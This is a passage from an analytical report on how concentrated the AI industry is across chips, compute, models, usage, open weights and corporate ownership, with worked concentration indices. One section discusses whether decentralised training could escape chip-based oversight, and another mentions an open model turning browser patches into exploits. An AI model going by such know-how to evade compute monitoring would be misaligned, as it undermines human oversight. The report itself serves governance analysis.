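| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

To turn these into shares, an analyst needs to know how many chips were working at the time. Chips take weeks or months to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a three-month delay, which means about 16 million of the 20 million were running. On that assumption, the five developers used only 38% of the world's working AI chips. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other workloads. If installation took six months, only 12 million chips would have been working and the five developers would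 have used 51% of them.

The same stock of chips looks very different depending on who gets the credit.

| Who gets the credit | Largest share | HHI | Parties needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, all chips sold | Google, 25% | 1,150–1,470 | 3 or 4 |
| Developers, all working chips | OpenAI, 11% | At least 325 | More than 5 |
| Developers, only the chips these five use | OpenAI, 28% | 2,220 | 2 or 3 |
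| The state where the owner is based | United States, at least 71% | 5,070–9,050 | 1 |

The second and third rows use the same five estimates. The second row treats those developers as competing for chips with every other use of AI. The third treats frontier AI as a separate market, which is better for asking who could train the next leading model, but it leaves out Chinese developers and anyone else below the top five.

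The contract determines which of the first two rows better describes control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips for years at a time. During that time, OpenAI decides what runs on them. The owner decides whether to renew the contract and, in a serious dispute, whether to keep the machines on. An owner may also be a competitor. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own models.

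A lease can move a lot of computing power without changing who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and appears above as SpaceXAI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the site's 300,000 H100 equivalents and part of a second site. Moving just the 300,000 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise the five-developer HHI from about 2,220 to 2,360 but leave the HHI by owner unchanged.

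It is not obvious which company should count as the user of some chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its cloud customers, and Epoch estimates that counting those machines would add around 25% to OpenAI's total. Epoch leaves them out because OpenAI doesn't operate them. That is reasonable when measuring who could train a model, but it would be more natural to credit them to OpenAI when measuring whose models people use.

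Developers that rent computing power may soon use a larger share of the world's total. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch imagines two developers that together use 20% of the world's AI computing power. If theirs quadruples every year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that this could continue without dramatic economic growth, because chipmakers would have to expand much faster than they do now. An analyst who tracked only who owns the chips would not notice the change while it was happening.

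The figures in the bottom row depend on what gives a state power over chips. The row counts chips by the country where their owner is headquartered, and its range is wide because the published totals don't give the owner's nationality for about 24% of them. Even at the lower end, one government has authority over the owners of most of the world's AI computing power. Counting chips by location could give a different result, since American cloud companies often build abroad, where the host government also has a veto.

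China's 5% share omits smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas. Epoch cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors were smuggled into China in 2024. Including them would add about half a percentage point.

### Chokepoints as a means of oversight

Sastry and colleagues see chokepoints as an opportunity as well as a danger. A government can track chips to find out who is training dangerous models, or to stop them. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Authorities can count the chips, and they have few suppliers to monitor because only a few companies make them.

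Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use this concentration. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips, require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or direct computing power toward useful research that markets neglect. More drastically, manufacturers could build limits into the chips, such as a cap on how many can be connected together. A register is easier to keep when only a handful of factories make the leading chips, because each factory can record every chip before it leaves. With hundreds of factories around the world, some would probably cheat or be overlooked.

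The features that make a chokepoint useful for regulation also make it useful for coercion. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, listing the centralisation of power among the risks of their approach. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, protecting privacy, reviewing the rules periodically and giving those affected procedural protections. Because these safeguards rely on a government respecting its own rules, they would be much less effective against one that wanted to use its control of chips to disable a rival.

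One of their proposals, multiparty control, reduces this danger by requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run. If any three of five keyholders could approve a run, blocking one would also take three, so nobody could do either alone. If all five had to agree, any one of them could block a run. The design therefore sets the threshold index for approving and for blocking a run, but it doesn't change how concentrated chip production is.

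Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to develop alternatives. China's gallium controls led to new projects in at least five countries, and to a $29.9 million US government grant for a plant that would recover gallium from industrial waste. American controls on AI chips had a similar effect in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's official sales. But China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen, so it may have lost more capacity to the controls than Huawei has yet replaced. A regulator that uses such controls therefore gains influence over current training runs, but may lose that influence in the next decade.

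### Could training escape the big data centres?

Overseeing AI through chips assumes that frontier training needs large, visible clusters. Decentralised training would spread the work over many smaller computers connected by the internet. If this worked for frontier models, developers would no longer need to own a vast data centre, and authorities would find training runs harder to detect.

The main difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, each layer of a model learns from an error signal that has passed through every later layer, so machines holding different layers must exchange data constantly. Some earlier projects reduced this traffic by giving each participant a full copy of the model and combining the copies only occasionally, but then every participant needs enough memory to train the whole model.

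Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe another approach, developed by the company Spheroid Labs. Their system divides a model into blocks and trains each block to recover the correct answer from a version with random noise added. Some blocks train on very noisy versions and others on cleaner ones, so that together they can turn pure noise into an answer. A worker trains one block without waiting for signals from the rest, then sends in its changes, which the system averages with those of other workers on that block.

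In a small single-processor test on Wikipedia text, the model's prediction error was 1.359 (lower is better), compared with about 1.32 for a similar model trained in the usual way. When six processors in one machine shared the work, the error was 1.385. A run over the public internet reduced the error from 5.580 to 1.811, which shows that the method can train a model over such connections, but not that it trains one as well.

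Toth and Oprisa also simulated workers with slow or unreliable connections. When 86% of the updates arrived in time, the model was almost as good as with perfect participation, but the simulated training took nearly five times as long. When only 22% arrived in time, the model was clearly worse. Volunteers' home computers would probably be less dependable than data centre machines, so a large project would have to choose between waiting for them and losing quality.

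Epoch AI estimates that a million H100 equivalents could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, which implies tens of thousands for each. That is thousands of times the computing power of BlockTrain's six-processor run. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the amount of computing used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year until at least early 2025, so a decentralised method has to improve quickly to avoid falling further behind.

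Even a successful method would disperse only part of the control. Participants would still depend on the companies that design and make chips. Someone would also have to hand out the blocks, decide which updates to accept and assemble the finished model. In BlockTrain's six-processor test, a single coordinator averaged the updates and assembled the model. Its role was much like that of a mining pool's leader, who owns few of the machines but chooses what they work on.

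## How concentrated are models, data and use?

By Akimitsu's main measure, models are the least concentrated layer of the AI stack. The HHI for their use was 1,149 in July 2026, compared with 1,410 for cloud services. Akimitsu also calculates the HHI for models in two other ways. It is about 490 when based on each developer's share of the frontier models released in 2025, and 5,539 when based on each country's share of those released in 2026 up to July. These two figures are equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares and fewer than two countries with equal shares.

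### Traffic, releases and countries

The figure of 1,149 comes from traffic on the routing platform OpenRouter. It leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot's own website or app, and every business that buys directly from a developer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's data to study open models because they found that its range of models and customers was limited and its figures were skewed towards models that customers cannot reach through another programming interface.

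OpenRouter probably handles only a small part of the market. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026. If OpenRouter kept 5% of what its customers paid (an assumed figure), customers were spending $2.8 billion a year through it. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. OpenRouter would then handle about 1.4% of that market.

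The shares on OpenRouter also change quickly. Asplund reports that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of its usage in March 2026 to more than half within months. According to OpenRouter, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests in the week beginning 19 October, and the three largest developers together had 65%. The developers' shares that week give an HHI of about 1,630.

Some of the rise since July may come from a change of unit between requests and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), since OpenRouter publishes both. In one week in late October, two DeepSeek models processed 52.8 trillion tokens, almost six times as many as the only OpenAI model in the top ten. In requests, DeepSeek led OpenAI by only 26.5% to 18.5%. Free offers also distort the ranking. A free version of a MiniMax model came fourth that week after its use rose more than tenfold. The third most-used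 model of the month, Space Bunny Alpha, came from a developer listed only as "stealth", so outsiders could not group it with that developer's other models.

The index of 490 has a different weakness, because it counts every model equally. Akimitsu's sample, which comes from Epoch AI, has 164 frontier models for 2025, or about three a week. A developer that released only one of them would add less than half a point to the index, even if its model were the best in the world. A rival could increase its share by releasing the same model in four sizes. The index is useful for judging how many organisations can build a model good enough to enter the sample, but not how much anyone depends on them.

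The country figure for 2026 is based on only 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. An index of 5,539 corresponds to 16 models from one country, six from another and one from a third. If one of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would have been 5,198. The 2025 figure is firmer because it covers 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, which puts the index between 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 were divided among countries. In 2023 the index was 2,977, so models are concentrated by country, though less than the 2026 figure alone would indicate.

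### Money and users

Revenue gives more weight to models that customers will pay for. You and Bye report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and that OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August. Together the two companies took more than half of the estimated $200 billion. Their shares could be higher if that total counts the same money twice, once when customers pay a coding-tool company and again when that company pays Anthropic for the model.

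OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are also not directly comparable, because the companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods. In September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reported the following month that it was actually $50 billion. The higher figure was an attempt to calculate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

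The choice changes the shares considerably. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of that month. On those figures, Anthropic has 62% of the two companies' combined revenue. If OpenAI's is counted as $70 billion, Anthropic has 54%, even though customers' spending is the same.

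The larger figure better measures how much customers rely on each developer's models, while the smaller one is closer to what OpenAI can spend. The $20 billion difference is a rough estimate of what partners earn as intermediaries between OpenAI and its customers. Mills quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, who explains that the choice of method depends partly on who controls the customer relationship.

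ChatGPT's lead among consumers is much larger, but its size depends on what is counted. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, reports that ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%. Among AI assistant apps at the end of May, their shares were 46.4%, 27.7% and 10.3%. ChatGPT had never before had less than half, according to Hale (2026) in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Yet EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives it more than 81% of combined web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. Counting sessions favours products that people open many times a day.

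Here are the resulting indices. All but the last leave out the smaller parties, and the last counts only ChatGPT.

| What is counted | When | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on OpenRouter | October 2026 | DeepSeek, 26.5% | About 1,630 |
| Generative AI revenue | August 2026 | Anthropic, about a third | At least 1,460 |
| AI assistant apps | May 2026 | ChatGPT, 46.4% | At least 3,030 |
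| Visits to chatbot websites | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 55.7% | At least 3,820 |
| Sessions on six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81% | At least 6,500 |

The three consumer figures are all higher than Akimitsu's for cloud services (1,410) and chip-design software (2,030). So whether models are the least concentrated layer depends on whose use we count. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can easily switch models, while many consumers stay with the chatbot they already know.

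Consumers do switch assistants, though. Claude's share of web visits rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year, and Gemini's from 13.6% to 24.2%. A large share of visits is therefore weaker evidence of lasting power than a similar share of advanced chip packaging would be. Google has a more durable advantage because it builds Gemini into its search engine, Android, Chrome and its office software, where people come across it without looking for an assistant. Web visit figures leave out most of that use.

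User totals cannot fill this gap. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), while the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The monthly total includes people who open Gemini only once in a month. 林 adds that Google's figure excludes AI Mode, a feature of its search engine with more than a billion monthly users. Even totals for the same period would not be shares, since many people use both products. This overlap reduces each company's power over its users, because someone who uses two chatbots can easily drop one.

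Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, though it gets only about a fifth as many web visits as ChatGPT. Business customers probably explain most of the difference, since You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have driven the recent growth in revenue. Web visits are therefore the better measure for an analyst worried about what the public reads, but they would badly understate how much companies depend on Anthropic.

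Which country leads depends on what is measured. In July 2026, Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic and American developers 33%. But at least 91% of visits to chatbot websites in October went to three American products. China's share of OpenRouter traffic gives its government less power than a similar share of gallium does, because hosts outside China can keep running models whose weights they already have. The government could still stop Chinese developers from publishing new ones.

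### How many developers are close to the best?

These shares don't show which developers could match the leading model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the index with 159.4 points in figures from May 2026. The number of developers near the frontier depends on how many points behind the leader still counts as near.

| Distance from the best score | Developers with a model in range |
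|---|---|
| 3 points | At least 2: OpenAI, Google |
| 5 points | At least 4: also Anthropic, Meta |
| 8 points | At least 5: also Moonshot |
| 10 points | At least 7: also Alibaba, Z.ai |

Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the choice of distance matters. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 156 to 167, and for Meta's Muse Spark about 151 to 164, so the count at five points could easily be wrong by one or two. Newer models have since replaced several of these. In November, Parekh put the best Anthropic and OpenAI models level and called the frontier "a two-horse race".

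How far a model can trail the best one and still be counted depends on the harm being considered. If the concern is that a developer could cut off a customer's access, the count should include every developer whose model that customer would accept as a substitute. Many customers could manage with a model ten points behind. A count of developers whose models could be used for hacking attacks may need a much narrower range.

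### What publishing the weights passes on

A developer that publishes its weights lets others run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and it cannot undo this later. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives an example from October 2026. Z.ai's open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot stop people who already have the weights from doing the same.

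Publishing a large model doesn't give others the hardware to run it or the means to make a better one. Users often don't get the training data either. Longpre and colleagues found that models with published training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, also require people to accept conditions or identify themselves before downloading.

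A developer that publishes one model doesn't have to publish the next. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most widely used open family, but Epoch lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in March 2026, as available only through an API. Companies that built on earlier Qwen models can keep using them, but for the newer one they depend on Alibaba in the same way that OpenAI's customers depend on OpenAI.

Open weights disperse more control when the open models are better. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. The lag in months is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

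Open models seem to lag further behind on some abilities. Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking (October 2026) and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026). Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. If that affects open models more than closed ones, the private tests give the better estimate.

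### Who dominates open models?

Longpre and colleagues calculated the HHI and the Gini coefficient for Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell steeply as thousands of volunteers adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It began to rise again in 2025 with the success of DeepSeek and Qwen.

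Their figures for models created in the year to August 2025 still look dispersed. The ten largest uploaders contribute only about 460 points to the HHI, and DeepSeek and Qwen together have 14% of downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes a much more concentrated market. In its data, Qwen had 46% of downloads by March 2026 (942 million of about 2.04 billion) and Llama had 23%. Those two families alone contribute about 2,680 points to the HHI.

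Qwen's share is ten times larger in Lambert and Brand's figures (46%) than in those of Longpre and colleagues (4.6%), although both teams studied Hugging Face. Part of the difference is real growth, since Lambert and Brand's data end seven months later and Qwen's downloads nearly tripled after September 2025. The rest comes from how the teams counted:

- Longpre and colleagues included image, speech and other models, while Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models.
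- Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day. Lambert and Brand's totals include repeated requests, many of them from automated software.
- In the ranking by Longpre and colleagues, the credit goes to whoever uploaded the file. The largest uploader, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers.

Crediting repackagers' downloads to the original developers, as Longpre and colleagues do in some of their analyses, is the better method for studying who designed the models. The downloads are better left with the repackagers when the question is who could tamper with a popular file.

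Downloads are a weak measure of use. A cloud company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a testing program may download a small model thousands of times without using it. Six small Qwen models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as six rival developers combined. On OpenRouter, which measures use in tokens, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models in January, with 31% and 27%. Meta's share had fallen from 37% to zero in a year.

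Derivatives, the models that people make by retraining an existing one, are better evidence of dependence because making them takes some effort. Qwen was the starting point for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, when Llama's share was 11%. The February 2026 shares imply an HHI of at least 4,880. Qwen's share is smaller but still large in research, where it accounted for 49.9% of the open-weight choices among scientific papers that used a single family of models, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

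Alibaba cannot switch off these derivatives, so its 69% share gives it less control than the same share of a cloud service would. But a flaw in a Qwen model, or a bias from its training, could pass into many of the models built on it. An analyst measuring that risk should count every derivative as a Qwen model.

### The gap between what laboratories have and what others can use

All these figures cover models that outsiders can use or download. A developer's most capable model may be finished but unreleased, or available only to a few customers.

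Two quantities describe this gap. Let F(t) be the highest score of any model that exists on day t, released or not, and let P(t) be the highest score among models open to the public. Then

size of the gap = F(t) − P(t)

length of the gap = t − the first day on which F reached P(t)

Suppose the best public model scores 160 and a laboratory has an unreleased model that scores 170. If a model inside some laboratory first reached 160 four months ago, the gap between internal and public models is 10 points in score and four months in time. The gap can close when the laboratory releases its model or when a rival catches up. The laboratory controls only the release, so a record of the gap should include how it closed.

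One score isn't enough because the delay before the public gets access can differ by ability, as it did with Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. In June it opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. For most tasks, the public got access about two months after the selected organisations. For tasks that the safeguards block, the public still didn't have equivalent access. An analyst needs to measure F and P separately for each ability and test the public version with its safeguards on.

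Those two months also exclude the time when only Anthropic's staff had the model. Selected organisations are in a weaker position than the developer because it can withdraw their access. If it approves 50 organisations, 51 parties can use the ability, but the developer alone decides who the other 50 are.

Models that nobody outside the developer can use are even harder to include. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and has no overall score for it. An analyst who relied only on public scores would set F equal to P and report a gap of zero, however far ahead the unreleased model was.

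The lead a laboratory gains by keeping a model to itself for three months can be roughly estimated from the pace of progress. If eight points take four months, as in Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, the lead is six points. But OpenAI took more than eight months to make the same gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at that pace the lead is only about three points.

A proper measurement would require developers to record four dates for each model: when training finished, when staff began to use it, when the first outsiders got access and when the public did. When internal use began, developers would also have to run the same tests that outside evaluators run after release. The score would still understate the laboratory's advantage if it could run many more copies of the model than its customers could afford. Parekh similarly points out that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI have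 far more computing power to use with their unreleased models than anyone outside.

### Why data has no comparable figure

An HHI is calculated from shares of a resource, and training data is hard to divide into meaningful shares. A million words of surgeons' notes and a million words of forum chat are the same quantity of text, but a developer building a medical model would value them differently.

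Data is also easy to copy. If a newspaper licenses its archive to five developers, each has the whole archive, so their shares add up to 500%. If it licenses the archive to only one, the other four have none, so the contract's terms matter more than the archive's size. Such contracts are usually private. Even among open models, 43% of downloads in 2025 were of models that disclosed nothing about their training data, according to Longpre and colleagues.

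Conversations with users are easier to attribute because each company keeps its own. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users give OpenAI a large supply of questions and reactions that no rival can buy. But a company's share of users is a poor measure of its share of useful data. A long session in which a programmer accepts or rejects each of a coding agent's repairs may improve a model more than thousands of requests for recipes. A developer may also have promised some customers not to train on what they type.

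Annotation firms recruit people to write and grade answers for models to learn from. Their revenues could in principle be used to calculate an HHI, but it would measure how concentrated the capacity to produce new data is, leaving out the data developers already have. The number of firms could also mislead if several of them recruited the same few specialists. A developer that bought the firm its rivals relied on could stop supplying them, and might learn from their past orders what they had been trying to teach their models.

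A more practical method is to start from an ability and ask which data a developer would need for it and could not get elsewhere. Everyday English may require no irreplaceable data, because so many sources can substitute for one another. Reading a rare kind of medical scan may require the records of two hospitals. If the model needed both sets, either hospital could prevent the developer from building that ability by refusing to share its records.

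## Who can give the orders?

Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic, rent it computing power and sell its models, but analysts usually count the three companies separately when calculating market shares. If either Google or Amazon could direct Anthropic, an analyst should count that company and Anthropic as one party, as with AntPool and the Bitcoin pools that sent out its templates. Whether either could do so depends on the kind of link it has with Anthropic.

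| Link | What its holder can do | What the link doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Collect a share of the profits and of any sale | A say, if the shares have no votes |
| Voting rights | Decide what shareholders decide, such as mergers and some board seats | Day-to-day management |
| Board appointment | Choose the people who hire and fire the chief executive | A guarantee that they will vote as the appointer wishes |
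| Exclusive supply | Set the terms, or refuse, while the customer has no alternative | A say in the customer's other decisions |
| Debt | Demand payment, and act against a borrower that defaults | Much influence while the borrower pays on time |
| Legal command by a state | Forbid or require an action, whoever owns the company | The staff and skills to do the work itself |

### A map of reported ties

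Cen and colleagues built their map of the AI industry automatically. For every month since November 2022, a program searches Google for the name of each of their 36 starting developers, together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "merger". It saves the pages it can open. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna then reads each page twice and lists every relationship between two organisations, with its type, direction and layer of the stack.

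The team merged different names for one organisation, such as DeepMind and Alphabet, and counted reports of the same tie in the same month only once. Of the remaining organisations, 4,520 appear at least three times. The team checked 50 ties by hand and found that 45 were right in every detail and one had the wrong status. They could not check the sources for the other four. The recorded ties are therefore mostly real, but this kind of check cannot find missing ones, and the team searched only in English.

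The table covers established ties between companies.

| Ties counted | Companies | Gini | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods, services or access | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 39.7 |
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 38.2 |
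| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 27.6 |

These figures measure how unevenly reported deals are spread among companies, not how concentrated power is. The top tenth of 3,677 companies is still about 368 companies. Ties are also not weighted by size, so a $10 billion investment counts the same as a small software partnership. A deal that journalists write about in five different months counts five times.

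The choice of search terms matters even more. All 15 of the best-connected companies were among the 36 names the program searched for. Snowflake, a data-storage company on that list, comes eighth with 481 ties. TSMC and ASML were not on the list and don't make the top 15, although nobody could build a leading AI chip without them. TSMC does come first when Cen and colleagues use the direction of each tie to rank suppliers by how far upstream they are.

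In hardware, companies' ties can be a poor guide to their market strength. An effective number of 18.4 suggests a fairly dispersed market, but if one firm sells 86% of AI accelerators, as Akimitsu reports, the effective number for that product is below 1.4. Cen and colleagues themselves expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration.

They also used an algorithm that groups organisations that share many neighbours. It put OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and US federal agencies. It put Google, a large shareholder in Anthropic, in a different group with Apple and Perplexity. The groups are a fair guide to who does business with whom, but an analyst who used them for clustering would merge Anthropic with its government customers and separate it from one of its owners.

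### Is the network becoming more concentrated?

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. They report that the Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and the effective number all rose overall between December 2022 and June 2026. But a higher effective number means lower concentration, so that measure contradicts their conclusion.

Many small newcomers could produce all three changes. Suppose a network has ten companies with ten ties each, and 90 more companies join with one tie each, while the original ten keep the same ties.

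| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 100 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.43 |
| Share of the top tenth | 10% | 53% |
| Effective number | 10 | 33 |
| Share of the largest company | 10% | 5.3% |

The Gini rises because the newcomers are much smaller than the original ten companies. The top tenth's share rises mainly because the top tenth now contains ten companies instead of one. Meanwhile, each of the original companies has lost almost half its share.

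Cen and colleagues infer that activity is growing faster among the largest companies than among the smaller ones. That may be true, but the same trends would appear if the largest companies had not grown at all. The combined share of a fixed number of companies, say the top five, would help settle the question.

### Partners, or parts of one company?

Microsoft is the best-known partner of a frontier developer. According to Quartz (2026), it has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and received a 27% stake when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The stake doesn't let Microsoft choose OpenAI's directors. Microsoft's exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's technology gave it more practical influence. OpenAI's head of revenue complained in a memo that the original terms had limited OpenAI's access to business customers.

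In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider deal. Microsoft reportedly considered suing both companies for breaching its exclusivity, until it and OpenAI revised their contract that April. The revision reduced Microsoft's influence over where OpenAI could sell, a change that a table of shareholdings would not have shown.

Amazon also invests in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Their shares, called Class N, generally have no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, these shares usually become voting shares only when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

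Cloud companies have other kinds of influence over Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that their online marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The marketplaces bill the customers and pass the money on after taking a fee. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google can also attach conditions to its money, and Nolan (2026) reports that $30 billion of the up to $40 billion more it committed in April depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones.

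Debt and ownership can be hard to separate in these deals. When Nolan described Amazon's position in June, part of it was convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares at the listing, but the agreement limited how much of the company it could own. Any money above the limit would become a note, so the same payment could be partly ownership and partly debt.

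Anthropic has a similar obligation under its rental contracts. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its future leases of computing power and infrastructure at $417 billion, about five years of revenue at its November pace. If revenue fell short, the suppliers could demand concessions, though they would also lose a huge customer if Anthropic failed. One of the suppliers is SpaceX, whose own AI models compete with Anthropic's.

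Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, so some of its money may return as sales. It committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. The size of its planned investment in OpenAI is less clear, because news reports from February 2026 that Cen and colleagues collected give very different amounts. One describes a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive said was "never a commitment", and another describes a deal of roughly $20 billion. An analyst who used the $100 billion figure would have overstated the investment about fivefold.

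We can test how much these partnerships matter by calculating concentration twice, once with the partners separate and once with them merged. For example, among AI assistant apps in May 2026, ChatGPT had a 46.4% share, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. The other 15.6% could add at most 243 points to the HHI, if one company had all of it.

| Who counts as one party | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
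| Nobody (lower bound) | 3,030–3,270 | 2 |
| Google and Anthropic | 3,600–3,840 | 2 |
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, linked through Amazon (upper bound) | 7,120–7,370 | 1 |

The last row merges any companies connected by an investment. Google is connected to Anthropic, Anthropic to Amazon, and Amazon to OpenAI, so all four count as one party, even though Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are fierce competitors. Nothing suggests that Amazon can direct the other three, so the row is only an upper limit on how concentrated the market could be. Merging just Microsoft and OpenAI would also change the Nakamoto coefficient if Microsoft's own assistant had as little as 3.7% of the market, because the merged party would then have a majority.

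The first row is best for someone worried about who decides what the assistants tell people, because Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes at Anthropic. The second row is more relevant to service interruptions, since Google supplies some of the chips that Claude runs on. Even for that purpose, it probably overstates concentration, because Anthropic has other suppliers.

### How much power does a 40% stake carry?

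Even when shares carry votes, a shareholder with 40% of the votes can have almost all the power or none, depending on how the other 60% is divided.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this. We list every coalition with enough votes to win, and call a member critical if the coalition would lose without them. A party's index is the number of coalitions in which it is critical, divided by the total for all parties:

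βᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Suppose A has 40%, B, C and D have 20% each, and a motion needs more than half the votes.

- A and any one other party have 60%, and both are critical. There are three such coalitions.
- A and any two others have 80%. Only A is critical, because the coalition would still have 60% without one of the others. There are three of these as well.
- B, C and D have 60% between them, and all three are critical.
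- All four together have 100%, and nobody is critical.

A is critical six times and the others twice each, so A's index is 6/12, or 50%. Dividing the other 60% differently changes the result.

| How the other 60% is divided | Index of the 40% holder |
|---|---|
| 51% and 9% | 0 |
| 30% and 30% | 33% |
| 20%, 20% and 20% | 50% |
| Sixty holders with 1% each | Over 99.99% |

In the last case, the large holder loses only if more than 50 of the 60 small holders vote the other way, which would almost never happen if each voted independently. But the index treats every coalition as equally likely. If the 60 small holders always voted together, they would be a single party with 60%, and the large holder would have no power. Clustering therefore matters as much here as it does for an HHI.

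### Founders with a majority

At some AI companies, the founder can win a shareholder vote without other shareholders' support. investingLive (2026) reports that Elon Musk had 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, when SpaceX filed for its listing in May 2026. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk had 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B.

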